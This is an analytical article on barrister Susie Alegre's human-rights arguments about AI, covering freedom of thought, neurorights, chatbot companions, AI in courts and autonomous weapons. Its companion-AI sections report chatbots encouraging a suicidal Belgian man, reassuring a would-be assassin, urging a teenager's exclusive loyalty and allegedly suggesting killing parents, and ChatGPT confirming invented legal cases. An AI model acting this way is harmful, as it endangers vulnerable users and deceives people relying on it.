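# Susie Alegre's human-rights critique of artificial intelligence

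## Alegre's career and her legal theory of freedom of thought

Susie Alegre is an international human-rights barrister who writes about technology. In two books, *Freedom to Think* (2022) and *Human Rights, Robot Wrongs* (2024), and in papers for lawyers and policy-makers, she argues that digital technology and artificial intelligence already threaten rights that international law protects, above all the right to think freely. She thinks governments would do more good by enforcing that law than by building new global institutions for AI. She bases this argument on a theory of freedom of thought that she first set out in 2017, when she was worried about Facebook, targeted political advertising and an app for pricing car insurance.

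Susie Alegre joined the bar in 1997 and practised criminal and extradition law before moving into policy, according to her Garden Court Chambers profile, *Dr Susie Alegre*. She worked for Amnesty International and the legal charity JUSTICE, on counter-terrorism for the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe in Warsaw, and on governance for the European Union in Uganda. She comes from the Isle of Man and was its Interception of Communications Commissioner from 2014 to 2022. Biographies give different chambers for her because she has moved. She was an associate at Doughty Street when she became a part-time judge in October 2021 (Doughty Street Chambers, *Susie Alegre appointed as a Deputy High Court Judge*), and Garden Court announced her arrival in January 2024 (Garden Court Chambers, *Dr Susie Alegre joins as a new associate tenant*). She is also a senior fellow of the Centre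 for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank that has published much of her work on freedom of thought. Since March 2022 she has sat on the commission that controls Interpol's files, to which people apply when they want the police organisation to correct or delete what it holds on them. INTERPOL's *About the CCF* lists her as a lawyer with data-protection expertise. Her term ends on 11 March 2027, and Red Notice Monitor's *The CCF elections part 1 every seat in play* (2026) does not name her among the members standing again.

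### What the law protects

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (UDHR), which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1948, is a statement of principles. Treaties such as the 1966 International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR) created binding obligations. Article 18 of both the UDHR and the ICCPR guarantees freedom of thought, conscience and religion, as does Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

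Many of the rights in these treaties are qualified. A state may limit privacy or free expression as long as it acts by law and the limit is necessary and proportionate, which is why police with a warrant may read a suspect's messages. Freedom of thought, like freedom from torture, is absolute, so no emergency justifies interfering with it. The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that interprets the ICCPR, confirmed this in 1993 in its General Comment No. 22, adding that no one may compel a person to reveal their thoughts. Alegre (2020) bases her argument on this distinction between qualified and absolute rights in *Protecting Freedom of Thought in the Digital Age*, a post for the Digital Freedom Fund.

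The absolute protection covers only the forum internum, the legal term for a person's inner thoughts, beliefs and opinions. Once someone manifests a thought, the protection becomes qualified. O'Callaghan and Shiner trace this distinction through the European Convention in *The right to freedom of thought in the European convention on human rights*.

States have positive obligations, meaning duties to protect people's rights against others, including companies. Without these duties, the right to freedom of thought would bind only governments and be of little use against Facebook. In *Protecting Freedom of Thought in the Digital Age*, a CIGI brief with the same title as her earlier post, Alegre (2021) interprets these obligations as requiring laws that stop businesses from intruding on people's thoughts. Strictly, her claim is that a government breaks the ICCPR by letting a social network do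 certain things, not that the network itself breaks it.

Courts have hardly used the right to freedom of thought, and it has almost never stopped anyone from doing anything. In *Freedom of thought* (2021), Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, made the first attempt within the UN system to spell out what the right contains. He counted more than 100 national constitutions that recognise it, and found that the Human Rights Committee had, with one possible exception, always decided complaints about it under some other right. The closest European authority Alegre could find was *Salonen v Finland* (1997), a dispute over what parents could name their child, in which the European Commission of Human Rights accepted that "thought" was broad enough to cover the parents' wish. She infers from this that the right has a very wide scope, covering even her choice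 of socks and her feelings about Monday mornings, which seems a fair reading.

### The three elements

Alegre's 2017 article *Rethinking Freedom of Thought for the 21st Century* divides the right into three elements: people may keep their thoughts private, no one may manipulate those thoughts, and no one may penalise people for them. She took this division from the legal scholar Ben Vermeulen's 2006 commentary on the European Convention.

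Her own contribution was to apply the elements of the right to everyday technology and to stress what follows from its being absolute. Under privacy law, a government can admit an intrusion and argue that it was justified, but it has no such defense once someone proves an interference with freedom of thought. Such a right would appeal to a litigator, but much then depends on where interference begins. Alegre conceded in the same article that this threshold was becoming harder to locate.

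Alegre kept the three elements in all her later writing, with adjustments. In a second CIGI brief, *Toward an International Agenda to Protect the Forum Internum* (Alegre, 2022), the third element forbids penalties for thoughts "alone", and she says explicitly that an attempt to get inside someone's mind can violate the right even if it fails. *Freedom to Think*, published the same year, places the right alongside the bans on torture and slavery.

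For privacy, the case closest to literal mind-reading comes from India. Shaheed reports that a court there accepted a form of brain scan as evidence that a murder defendant had lied about her memories, and sentenced her to life imprisonment. Such tests assume that a brain responds differently to things it already knows, so a recording made while a suspect hears details of a crime might show that the suspect had experienced it. The science is heavily contested, and according to later accounts, which name the defendant as Sharma, a higher court overturned the conviction.

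Sharma's case is an awkward illustration of the first element, privacy of thought, though. If the scan misread her brain, it revealed none of her thoughts, and the wrong she suffered was punishment for thoughts attributed to her. Shaheed holds that punishing a person for inferred thoughts may violate the right whether or not the inference was accurate. Inaccurate mind-reading therefore belongs mostly under the third element, which concerns punishment, and the privacy element becomes more important as the machines improve.

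Improvement has been uneven. Shaheed cited one brain-imaging study that identified suicidal thoughts with up to 91 per cent accuracy, but he added that performance fell sharply outside the laboratory and that the equipment reportedly could not decode thoughts that researchers had not defined beforehand. Emotion recognition, software that guesses feelings from faces, voices or heart rates, is much further into ordinary use on much weaker foundations. According to reports that Shaheed collected, Chinese authorities use it to look for "criminal" states of mind in public; and a 2018 study found that some systems judged black faces angry twice as often as white ones. (The EU has since banned some uses of emotion recognition by ordinary legislation.)

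Alegre began her 2017 argument with research on Facebook likes rather than brain scans. In 2015, Cambridge University researchers had shown that a computer could judge a person's character from their likes better than their close friends and family could. Alegre argued that someone who likes a post about Salvador Dalí has chosen to disclose a taste for Dalí, but not the psychological profile that an analyst extracts from a few hundred such likes, and that accepting terms and conditions nobody reads does not amount to consent.

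### Whether the targeting worked

The same profiling research led to her main example of manipulation, the political data firm Cambridge Analytica. The firm advertised a technique it called behavioural microtargeting, which involved inferring a voter's personality from their data, then showing that voter the message most likely to sway someone of that type. The Trump campaign reportedly used the technique in 2016, and some reports linked it to the Leave.EU campaign in Britain's referendum on EU membership. Alegre called this an attempt to interfere with freedom of thought "on a grand scale".

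Alegre acknowledged at the time that people doubted whether Cambridge Analytica's methods worked, citing a *New York Times* report from March 2017 in which many in the industry scoffed at the firm's claims. There is better evidence that tailoring and ranking can influence people in general. A study of 3.7 million people, which Shaheed cites, suggests that psychologically tailored advertising can shift decisions significantly more than traditional advertising. In five experiments in the United States and India, reordering search results moved the preferences of undecided voters by 20 per cent or more. None of this shows that Cambridge Analytica changed the outcome of a vote.

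Alegre argues that a technique need not succeed to violate freedom of thought. In her view, waiting for proof that someone has manipulated an electorate would mean acting too late, so lawyers should ask whether the premise of the technique is unlawful. She borrows environmental law's precautionary principle, which calls for action against harm that is scientifically plausible but uncertain. This protects her theory from doubts about whether Cambridge Analytica's methods worked, but it also broadens the right. If even failed attempts can breach it, the absolute right prohibits trying to change minds in certain ways, which could affect the many people whose jobs involve persuasion.

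In 2019 the Spanish Constitutional Court held that political microtargeting threatened "ideological freedom", the Spanish constitution's version of the right to freedom of thought. The ruling, one of the very few on Alegre's side, offers some support for taking microtargeting seriously without proof of its effects.

Alegre illustrated the penalty element with a scheme that never launched. In 2016 a British car insurer wanted to read young drivers' Facebook posts and price their cover by personality. It would have treated short sentences, lists and firm arrangements to meet as signs of conscientiousness, and exclamation marks and frequent use of "always" and "never" as possible signs of overconfidence. Facebook refused access under its privacy policy. Alegre expected employers to adopt similar methods, and the Cambridge researchers had suggested that recruiters could use such profiles to match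 candidates to jobs. The legal scholar Nita Farahany later told Shaheed's inquiry that employers who monitor workers' brain activity might one day punish them for thinking about joining a union.

This element looks least settled in hiring. Every job interviewer tries to infer what goes on in a stranger's mind, and rejecting a candidate who seems careless penalises them, in a loose sense, for a trait of character. In Alegre's examples, however, the applicant doesn't know which data the employer is using, can't contest the inference and may never have agreed to be judged. Those are real grievances, but data-protection and discrimination law already address much of them. Freedom of thought adds most to those laws when the inference concerns an opinion, as in the union example, and least when it concerns punctuality.

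### The UN's version

Shaheed's report lists four attributes of freedom of thought, compared with Alegre's three elements. Two of his, the freedom not to reveal one's thoughts and the freedom from punishment for them, closely match hers. His third, protection against "impermissible alteration" of thought, is broader than protection against manipulation because it also covers coercion (force or threats) and modification (acting directly on the brain, as with drugs or electrical stimulation given without consent). It is also more cautious, since "impermissible" implies that some alteration is allowed, whereas Alegre had written in 2017 that any technology designed to manipulate how people think or feel would arguably be unlawful, whatever its purpose.

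The fourth attribute, which has no counterpart in Alegre's list, would oblige states to foster an environment in which people can think freely, through education, access to information and a varied press. Some people Shaheed consulted feared that a government responsible for creating ideal conditions for thought would use that duty as a pretext for propaganda. Alegre is also concerned with a healthy flow of information, but she treats the state's duties as a way to secure her three elements rather than as a separate element.

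The UN report cites Alegre only once, although its account fits hers well. A footnote lists her among several people and organisations that made submissions on "extended" thought, the theory that a diary, notebook or search history can be part of a person's thinking and not merely a record of it. Shaheed did not adopt the theory. He pointed out that absolute protection for such things would cause problems, including in the justice system, and that privacy law already gives them qualified protection.

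### Her case against new neurorights

Some scholars have concluded that the existing right to freedom of thought is inadequate for new technologies. Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel proposed a right to mental self-determination in 2014, and Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno argued for a set of new human rights in 2017. By 2021, Chile and Spain had proposed "neurorights" legislation to protect the brain and its activity.

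Alegre has opposed new rights from the start. In the 2017 article, she argued that freedom of thought is already absolute and that nothing in its wording excludes brain implants or personality profiling. The proposed replacement would be a limited right, so a state that accepted it would be accepting that some interference with the mind is justifiable, and people would have less protection than they now have on paper. In the 2022 brief, she added that a technology's purpose matters, not its type, so a right defined around neurons would not cover a social-media feed designed to do the same thing as a brain implant.

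Alegre does want other new laws. The same brief suggests a UN special envoy for the forum internum, legal force for the precautionary principle and even a new convention, modelled on the treaties against slavery and torture, which spelled out states' duties under existing prohibitions. Her dispute with the neurorights camp is therefore narrower than it sounds, since both sides want detailed rules. Her objection to a weaker substitute is reasonable, but it depends on courts one day interpreting the existing right as broadly as she does, and so far they have mostly declined to interpret it at all.

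### What persuasion would stay lawful

The Guardian's reviewer of *Freedom to Think* asked what kinds of persuasion would remain lawful if Alegre were right. In 2017 she had suggested that even Britain's "Nudge Unit", which uses behavioural science to steer people towards healthier or thriftier choices, would have to be careful, because good intentions cannot excuse a breach of an absolute right. Yet everyday persuasion includes parents coaxing children into eating vegetables and advertisers selling cars with pictures of mountains. The states that drafted the ICCPR had reasoned that its ban on coercion should not extend to "moral or intellectual persuasion".

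The psychologist Simon McCarthy-Jones, otherwise an ally, has a related worry. In *The Autonomous Mind* (2019), he called it urgent to define the right's scope, and he has warned that an absolute right without a definition could override other interests. For example, if a search history counts as thought under the extended-thought theory, no warrant could authorize access to it, even in a murder inquiry.

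Alegre's fullest answer came in *Freedom of Thought* (2024), a CIGI special report she wrote with Aaron Shull, the think tank's managing director. They concede that influence does not in itself violate the right, and that people need other people's ideas to think at all. They then describe four technologies, from least to most invasive. The first is the persuasive design of social media, including profiling and feeds designed to hold attention. The second is eye-tracking, which can follow a shopper's gaze and pupils and show a marketer when interest fades. The third is brain imaging combined with AI language models. In 2023, neuroscientists at the University of Texas used this combination to reconstruct, imprecisely, stories that people were hearing or imagining, which went somewhat beyond the limits Shaheed had described two years earlier. The fourth is the implanted brain-computer interface,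 such as the one Elon Musk's company Neuralink had placed in a first human patient by January 2024. Alegre and Shull also expect human-like AI assistants to add to the pressure on freedom of thought.

To separate lawful influence from unlawful manipulation they take over four criteria from Shaheed (consent, concealment, unequal power and harm) and find each of them wanting. Consent matters, but a person cannot sell an absolute right, and few users understand what they are agreeing to. Concealment is evidence of bad intent more than a test in itself. Harm does no work at all on their account, since they hold that manipulation is harmful by definition, and one can't pick out the manipulative cases by looking for harm if one must first know which cases are manipulative. They propose that a new legal test should also weigh:

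- the scope and scale of the practice;
- whether people know that someone is using it on them;
- whether they can understand its impact;
- whether its design bypasses their rational faculties;
- how intense the exposure is and how long it lasts;
- whether it targets particular biases or vulnerabilities, especially with insider data;
- any imbalance of power;
- the practical ability to say no.

This answers the reviewer in the easy cases. A labelled election poster meets almost none of these conditions, while a feed that learns a teenager's insecurities and exploits them for hours a day meets nearly all of them. The list is less helpful for cases in between. A supermarket's loyalty scheme, for example, operates on a huge scale and uses data that customers can't see, but nobody has to join. Alegre and Shull don't assign weights to the factors or say how many would be enough.

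The eight-factor test also creates a tension that they don't address. An absolute right was attractive because nobody could balance it against anything else, but weighing eight factors is a balancing exercise. The balancing now decides whether there was an interference, rather than whether an interference was justified. That may be unavoidable (courts have had to decide how much suffering amounts to torture), and it would calm McCarthy-Jones's fear of a right that overrides everything else. But it means that freedom of thought could differ less in practice from a well-enforced right to privacy than Alegre's rhetoric implies.

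Alegre and Shull want the Human Rights Committee to settle the test in a new General Comment, with examples of technologies that cross the line, because waiting for courts to draw that line case by case would take too long. Shaheed had asked for a general comment in 2021, and an advisory committee of the UN Human Rights Council also asked for one in a 2024 draft report on neurotechnology.

In their 2024 report, Alegre and Shull go too far in describing freedom of thought as jus cogens, a peremptory norm that binds every state whatever treaties it has signed. They say that the international community has granted it this status alongside the bans on torture and slavery. In 2022 the International Law Commission, the UN body that works on codifying international law, published a list of recognised peremptory norms. It includes the bans on torture, slavery, aggression, genocide, crimes against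 humanity, and racial discrimination and apartheid, as well as the basic rules of humanitarian law and the right of self-determination, but not freedom of thought. The Commission did not present the list as exhaustive, so the omission does not refute the claim. But the support that CIGI prints for it is a passage from *Freedom to Think* arguing that the right is absolute. A treaty can make a right absolute for the states that join it, while peremptory status requires acceptance by the community of states as a whole. The difference hardly matters to Alegre's argument for countries that have ratified the ICCPR, since the treaty already forbids any limit on freedom of thought. It does matter for China, the source of some of the most troubling examples of emotion recognition, which has signed the ICCPR but never ratified it.

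## Chatbot companions and the Belgian suicide case

Early in 2023 a Belgian health researcher in his thirties, with a wife and two young children, took his own life after six weeks of intense conversation with a chatbot called Eliza. Alegre heard about him from a colleague in Belgium. In the Pondering AI podcast episode *Righting AI with Susie Alegre*, she said that two things drove her to write *Human Rights, Robot Wrongs*: his death and the talk of ChatGPT replacing novelists. Her earlier work on manipulation had mostly concerned profiling and feeds, which choose what a person sees, whereas companion AI talks with the person through a chatbot designed or sold to act as a friend, romantic partner or confidant.

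### What is known about the case

Nearly all the public evidence comes from one newspaper, La Libre. For *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza* (2023), it interviewed the widow for two hours and read conversations saved on her husband's computer and phone. It gave the couple the pseudonyms Claire and Pierre to protect their children.

What is known of Pierre's history before Eliza comes from Claire. She said he had become anxious about the climate about two years earlier, put his doctorate aside, lost faith in any human solution and withdrawn from his family. A year before his death, she had pushed him to go to an emergency department, where the psychiatrist on duty saw no reason to keep him or prescribe treatment. By her account, he was already isolated when he found the chatbot, which complicates the use of his case to argue that chatbots cause isolation.

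The conversations are better documented, though only La Libre's journalists have described them firsthand. They found that Eliza agreed with Pierre almost systematically, never contradicted him and seemed to feed his worries. It told him that he loved it more than his wife and that it would stay with him forever. When he shared suicidal thoughts, the chatbot did not try to dissuade him, according to Belga News Agency's *'We will live as one in heaven'*. De Standaard, another Belgian newspaper, tried the same technology and concluded that it could encourage suicide, according to a translation posted under the title *Chatbot convinces Belgian to commit suicide*.

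Claire was convinced that her husband would still be alive without Eliza, and a psychiatrist who had treated him agreed. Other journalists were less sure. In *Is it true that only a chatbot encouraged a man to commit suicide?*, Tim Verheyden of the Flemish broadcaster VRT wrote that his newsroom had known of the case for weeks and had asked the family's intermediary whether earlier psychological problems, psychosis or medication might have affected Pierre. The intermediary dismissed the questions as intrusive, and VRT dropped the interview. Verheyden thought the published excerpt showed at most that the chatbot had not stopped Pierre.

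No court or official inquiry is known to have ruled on the death. Belgium's secretary of state for digitalisation called it "a grave precedent" and wanted to establish who was responsible. The chatbot's founder said his team was working on safety, and the app began directing people who mentioned suicide to prevention services.

### From an agreeable machine to coercive control

Alegre begins with how the software replies. Someone who knows they are typing to a machine can still treat it as a person who is always available, always interested and never disapproving. She thinks this makes its suggestions unusually persuasive.

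The chatbot then replaces people who might have disagreed with the user. In another podcast interview, The Evolving Leader's *Being Human in the Age of AI with Susie Alegre*, she objects to the common defence that people open up to AI therapists because they don't judge. Judgement is part of empathy, she says, and sometimes a person badly needs to hear that their plan is terrible. Users who are used to constant admiration will also find real friends disappointing, and may withdraw further. They end up depending on a company that can downgrade the companion and charge to restore it.

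*Against the Corporate Capture of Human Connection* (Alegre, 2024) compares how chatbots treat users with coercive control, the pattern of domination and isolation that some countries treat as a crime between partners. As evidence, Alegre cites messages in which Eliza competed with Pierre's wife and Microsoft's Bing chatbot told the journalist Kevin Roose that he didn't love his spouse.

The comparison describes the user's position rather well. It works less well as law. In England and Wales the offence concerns two people with a personal connection, and prosecutors can't charge a chatbot. They would have to look to the company, and a system built to keep people talking could produce jealous lines without anyone at the company planning to break up a marriage. (A company that learned of the pattern and carried on selling the product would be much harder to excuse.)

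In an interview excerpted by Practice Source, Alegre said that the Belgian case engaged the rights to life and to family life as well as freedom of thought. She again places the duty on governments, which may be breaching their positive obligations by letting companies sell such products. On freedom of thought, she relies on the ban on manipulation and goes further than in her work with Shull. In The Breaker's *'Freedom of thought is freedom from manipulation'*, she says that anything that purports to replace human interaction is manipulation, whatever it says to the user. The eight-factor test includes whether people know what is being done to them and can refuse it. A clearly labelled companion that was easy to leave might pass that test but would still count as manipulation under the standard she gave The Breaker.

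### The Windsor Castle intruder

Alegre often pairs the Belgian case with that of Jaswant Singh Chail, who was carrying a loaded crossbow when police arrested him in the private grounds of Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021. He said he was there to kill the Queen. Alegre says his AI girlfriend praised and encouraged him, whereas a real girlfriend might have talked him out of it, called the police or faced charges herself.

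The judge's sentencing remarks in *R v Chail* (Hilliard, 2023) support part of this. Chail created a companion called Sarai on the app Replika and told it he was an assassin. It said it did not think he was mad, and it reassured him when he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned. A psychiatrist who treated him thought he would have been particularly vulnerable to its encouragement in his lonely and suicidal state.

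But Chail joined Replika on 2 December 2021. He had bought the crossbow on 9 November and, by his own account, had conceived the plan early that year. He had also heard voices and seen what he called angels since childhood. Not all of the chatbot's replies encouraged him. When he said that he would probably die, Sarai replied that his purpose was to live, and he told police that remembering those words in the castle grounds made him give himself up. His account may be self-serving, and Sarai had also agreed that they would be united in death. Still, the case is poor evidence that a chatbot creates a violent plan. It does show that a commercial product gave approving replies to a plan its user had described in plain words, which is alarming.

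### The lawsuits

Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, marketed its product as "AI that feels alive", according to the campaign group Public Citizen. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, took his own life after falling in love with one of its chatbots, modelled on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. In one message, the chatbot told him to stay loyal and not to entertain the interest of other women. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company in 2024. A second suit that December alleged that the company's chatbots had encouraged a child to self-harm and suggested killing his parents over limits on screen time.

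Garcia's case produced the only substantive ruling in this area. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed and declined, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was constitutionally protected speech. Character.AI settled before trial, and the settled cases were dismissed in October 2026, according to the court dockets cited in Moen's *AI chatbot lawsuits* (2026). The company went bankrupt the same month, as Harrison Dupré reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). Talk 650 KSTE's *Character.AI Files For Bankruptcy, Disney To Buy Assets For $20 Million* (2026) reports that it planned to sell some assets to Disney for $20 million. Oregon and a bipartisan group of other states then asked for protections for children in the bankruptcy, as Nguyen announced in *Attorney General Rayfield Takes Action to Protect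 Kids and Consumers* (2026).

More recent lawsuits concern general-purpose chatbots. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in 2025. Florida sued the company in 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. These states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI points to its protections for younger users. Moen found that, as of 25 October 2026, no court had held any chatbot company liable for a death or injury. Because of the settlements, no jury decided whether the chatbot caused Setzer's death.

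### Molly Russell

A coroner has made an official finding about causation in a case that did not involve chatbot companions. Molly Russell was 14 when she died in London in 2017, after recommendation algorithms had shown her text, images and video about suicide and self-harm. Executives from Meta and Pinterest had to answer questions at her inquest. In 2022 the coroner concluded that online content had contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way", alongside her depression. Alegre uses the inquest in her book as an example of holding companies to account, according to the New Statesman's *In defence of the new luddism* (2024), which adds that the case helped to bring about Britain's Online Safety Act 2023.

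The inquest supports Alegre on one point, since it shows that a public body can examine the evidence and find that software played a part in a death without calling it the only cause. Nobody has done this for Pierre's death. The inquest can't settle much about chatbot companions, though, because the algorithms in that case selected other people's material to show to a depressed child and did not pose as her friend.

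### Whether companions make people lonelier

Individual tragedies are weak evidence of cause, partly because so many people now use chatbots. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) points out that OpenAI's own figures imply more than a million ChatGPT conversations a week involving suicidal thoughts or intent. Among that many people in distress, some would die whatever the chatbot said, and a list of cases can't show which people a chatbot pushed towards suicide. Fraser and colleagues accept that the incidents do not establish general causality, but treat them as warnings that reveal plausible mechanisms, which seems about right.

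Much of the writing on those mechanisms is conceptual. In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) propose that companions do harm because, for example, the relationship has no natural end or the software acts anxious about being abandoned. They describe these links as speculative hypotheses for others to test. By their definition, a companion harms someone who ends up worse off than they would have been without it, or with a more responsibly designed one. Claire claims that Pierre would have been better off without Eliza. On the evidence, it is easier to believe that he would have been better off with a better-designed Eliza, which would at least have responded to what he was telling it.

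*Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises a 2025 observational analysis of 35,390 excerpts from conversations with companion chatbots. The analysis identified six types of harmful chatbot behaviour, including facilitating self-harm, but did not establish how this behaviour affects users over time.

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to a companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In a further week-long study, a companion consistently reduced loneliness. A week is too short to test Alegre's worry, which is about what happens to friendships over months or years.

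Fang and colleagues ran a longer trial with 981 people over four weeks, published as *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025). They randomly assigned participants to use a chatbot by text or through one of two voices, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. People using the voice versions at first seemed less lonely and dependent than those using text, but the difference shrank among heavy users. Across all groups, people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, depended on it more and socialized less with other people.

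This last result appears to match Alegre's prediction, but the experimenters did not assign how much time people spent with the chatbot, so lonely people may have talked to it more. The experiment also had no group without a chatbot. The two studies are compatible if short use comforts most people while heavy use harms some, but neither study shows this, and neither tested people in Pierre's condition.

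There is even less evidence about young people, the group Alegre worries about most. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, estimated in 2025 that 52 per cent of American teenagers used AI companions at least a few times a month. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) found that emotional harms correlated with chatbot use among adults and minors, but that scientific research on minors was limited.

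### Whether to ban them

In her 2024 article, Alegre suggests that countries ban the sale of AI designed to replace human emotional relationships, with heavy penalties for companies that try to evade the ban. She told Pondering AI that legislators could instead forbid sales only to under-18s. She usually prefers enforcing existing law to writing more of it, but supports new laws in specific areas where a short, clear rule could work quickly. Her precedent is subliminal advertising, which European legislators banned without waiting for proof that such advertising worked. She finds technical guardrails insufficient because they deal with dangerous messages but leave the substitute relationship in place.

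Supporters of adult choice can point to the people who use these products without coming to harm. Fraser and colleagues want strict regulation, but they report that users generally know they are talking to software, that the stereotype of the socially deficient user has little support, and that companions often supplement human relationships. Human-rights law also protects an adult's choice of whom or what to confide in, as part of private life. Alegre says she is not passing moral judgement on users, but she also writes that nobody needs an AI friend. A housebound widow might reasonably reply that this is for her to decide. If companions violate an absolute right, her consent doesn't matter. But the claim that they do depends on the broad definition of manipulation that Alegre gave The Breaker, and the experiments so far don't support applying it to every companion.

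A ban would also hurt some people already attached to a companion, as Alegre's warning about dependence implies. When OpenAI and Replika toned down their chatbots' emotional behaviour, users reported a sense of loss. This harm is a stronger reason to phase in restrictions than to avoid them.

The case for an under-18 ban is stronger, because the law already restricts what children can buy and children are less able to judge how a product affects them. The GUARD Act, a bipartisan bill in the US Senate, would impose such a ban, while the CHAT Act would let minors use companions through a parent-registered account. ITIF, a technology-policy think tank, opposed such measures in *Bans on AI companions hurt the kids they aim to protect* (2025). By then, Character.AI had announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s.

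Either ban needs a definition of companion AI, and the Belgian case shows how hard that is to write. Alegre told The Evolving Leader that she didn't think anyone had been selling Eliza as a relationship. If she is right, a ban on selling companions might have missed the product that prompted her book, and it would probably miss ChatGPT too. The Virginia report concluded that separating "AI companions" from other chatbots makes little sense for policy, since people turn to both for intimacy and support.

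The family-law scholar Clare Huntington, like Alegre, starts from the law on abusive relationships, but she proposes narrower safeguards. According to Columbia University's *The Law of Attachment*, she wants companies to disclose that the emotion is simulated, let users leave, and prevent manipulative or coercive intimacy. This would address Alegre's complaint about coercive control while leaving adults free to use companions that meet these standards.

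Legislators have mostly chosen safeguards. Fraser and colleagues compare laws in New York and California, which both require companies to detect signs of suicidal thinking and refer users to crisis services. New York also requires companies to remind users, at the start and every three hours, that they are talking to a machine. California requires similar reminders for children and for adults whom the chatbot might mislead, and companies there must take reasonable steps to keep sexually explicit material from minors. California's law appears to cover ChatGPT, but New York's may not. Australia's code applies to any service that could generate harmful material, including those that aren't companion chatbots. High-risk services must check users' ages and control access, and penalties reach A$49.9 million. In Britain, 31 organisations and individuals backed an amendment in March 2026 that would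 make it a crime to deploy unsafe chatbots, according to MLex's *Criminalize unsafe AI chatbots, campaigners urge UK government* (2026).

Fraser and colleagues think reminders do little for people who already know they are talking to software. They want companies to owe users a general duty of care. Pierre knew Eliza was a chatbot. Under the New York or California rules, it would have had to give him a crisis line when he wrote about suicide, which might have helped. But neither law would have required it to disagree with him in the weeks before, or to stop competing with his wife.

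## Replacing people in courts, war, care and the arts

Alegre objects that chatbot companions take the place of a person, and she makes the same objection to other uses of AI throughout most of *Human Rights, Robot Wrongs*. She thinks lawyers, soldiers, carers and novelists bring something to their work, such as judgement or company, while a machine supplies only the end product. The people who remain spend their time checking or tending the machine. When it goes wrong, the maker, the buyer and the user can each blame the others, which weakens any right that depends on someone being answerable.

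Alegre tends to treat two separate claims as one. The first is that machines do these jobs badly, and the second is that people should do them, or at least be responsible for them, however good the machines become. Most of her evidence for the first claim is from 2023 and 2024, and some of it is now out of date. The second claim has held up better because it doesn't depend on the state of the technology.

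### Courts

In the Humanism Now podcast interview *Susie Alegre on the Algorithmic Assault on Human Rights*, Alegre describes American lawyers who used ChatGPT in 2023 to prepare a submission that cited nonexistent cases. When the court queried the cases, the lawyers asked ChatGPT again, got the answer that they were real, along with excerpts, and filed the excerpts too. The court fined and reprimanded them. Judges have also consulted ChatGPT, and Alegre's book portrays them unfavourably too, according to Marina Wheeler's review in the New Statesman. Alegre fears for the right to a fair trial and warns of a legal process "as fair as a medieval witch trial".

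On the podcast, Alegre cited research in which AI trained on US federal cases got the legal analysis wrong 60 to 80 per cent of the time. House of Ethics' *“Human Rights, Robot Wrongs” by Susie Alegre*, a summary of the book, gives the range as 69 to 88 per cent. These figures describe tools from 2024 or earlier and are not a guide to current models. In an argument that doesn't rely on error rates, Alegre told The Evolving Leader that even radically better models would still be "word predictor machines", and that predicting words is not legal analysis. This argument seems weak, because a client whose chatbot finds the right precedent has little reason to care how it did so.

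Her concern about who decides is stronger. The ICCPR guarantees a hearing before a competent, independent and impartial tribunal. A judge who adopts a chatbot's answer lets a company's product make part of the decision, and the parties can't question that product and may not know it was used. That would be unfair to the losing side even if the answer was right.

Scott Allender, who co-hosts The Evolving Leader, put it to Alegre that many people can't afford a lawyer. She doubted that invented advice was better than nothing. She expects two tiers of justice, in which the rich keep their "Rolls Royce lawyers" and everyone else submits rubbish to the courts, which may contaminate the case law. She would accept AI for small consumer disputes, for finding a settlement figure where only money is at stake, and for searching thousands of documents. But a tenant facing eviction has more at stake than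 a shopper with a faulty kettle and often has no lawyer, so a fairly reliable chatbot might be the tenant's best available source of advice.

Alegre also thinks AI makes the lawyer's job worse. On Pondering AI, she said that a lawyer who has to verify everything becomes a "second-rate editor and fact checker for a machine". This is true when checking takes as long as writing, but checking is often faster. Confirming that a case exists takes a few minutes, which makes the American lawyers' failure harder to excuse and the tool more useful than she suggests.

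Automation bias is people's tendency to trust a machine's output over contrary evidence in front of them. Alegre's main British example is the Post Office scandal. Errors in Horizon, the Post Office's computer system, led courts to wrongly convict hundreds of sub-postmasters and sub-postmistresses of theft, fraud and false accounting, and some went to prison. Managers refused to accept that the system was at fault.

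Horizon was ordinary software with no AI in it, so the scandal is not evidence about the reliability of AI. It does show that institutions can believe a machine over hundreds of people even when the machine doesn't seem intelligent. Automation bias is probably only part of the explanation. Wheeler also mentions the willingness of Post Office and Fujitsu employees to tolerate injustice to protect a corporate reputation. A manager who suspects a fault and keeps quiet is using the software's output as an excuse rather than trusting it too much, so teaching him about automation bias would not have helped the people he prosecuted.

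### War

The right to life forbids arbitrary killing. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, explains that in armed conflict, humanitarian law helps determine which killings are arbitrary. Attackers must distinguish fighters from civilians and must not attack when they expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage.

Alegre concentrates on this second requirement, proportionality. She told The Evolving Leader that the test is what a reasonable human commander would decide, so if no human makes the decision, nobody can be certain that an attack will be proportionate. She adds in the book that AI is prone to inexplicable errors, and concludes that in a fully autonomous weapon "this means arbitrary killing".

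Defenders of these weapons reply that real commanders are often unreasonable. Quillette's *In Defence of Combat Robots* (2018) argues that human weaknesses in combat are well documented and stay much the same, while technology keeps improving. The reasonable commander is a legal standard, and a machine might one day meet it more often than frightened soldiers do. If so, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths. But it would be hard to know when a machine had met the standard, because there is no agreed answer on when destroying a bridge justifies killing the people on it, and engineers would need one to test the machine.

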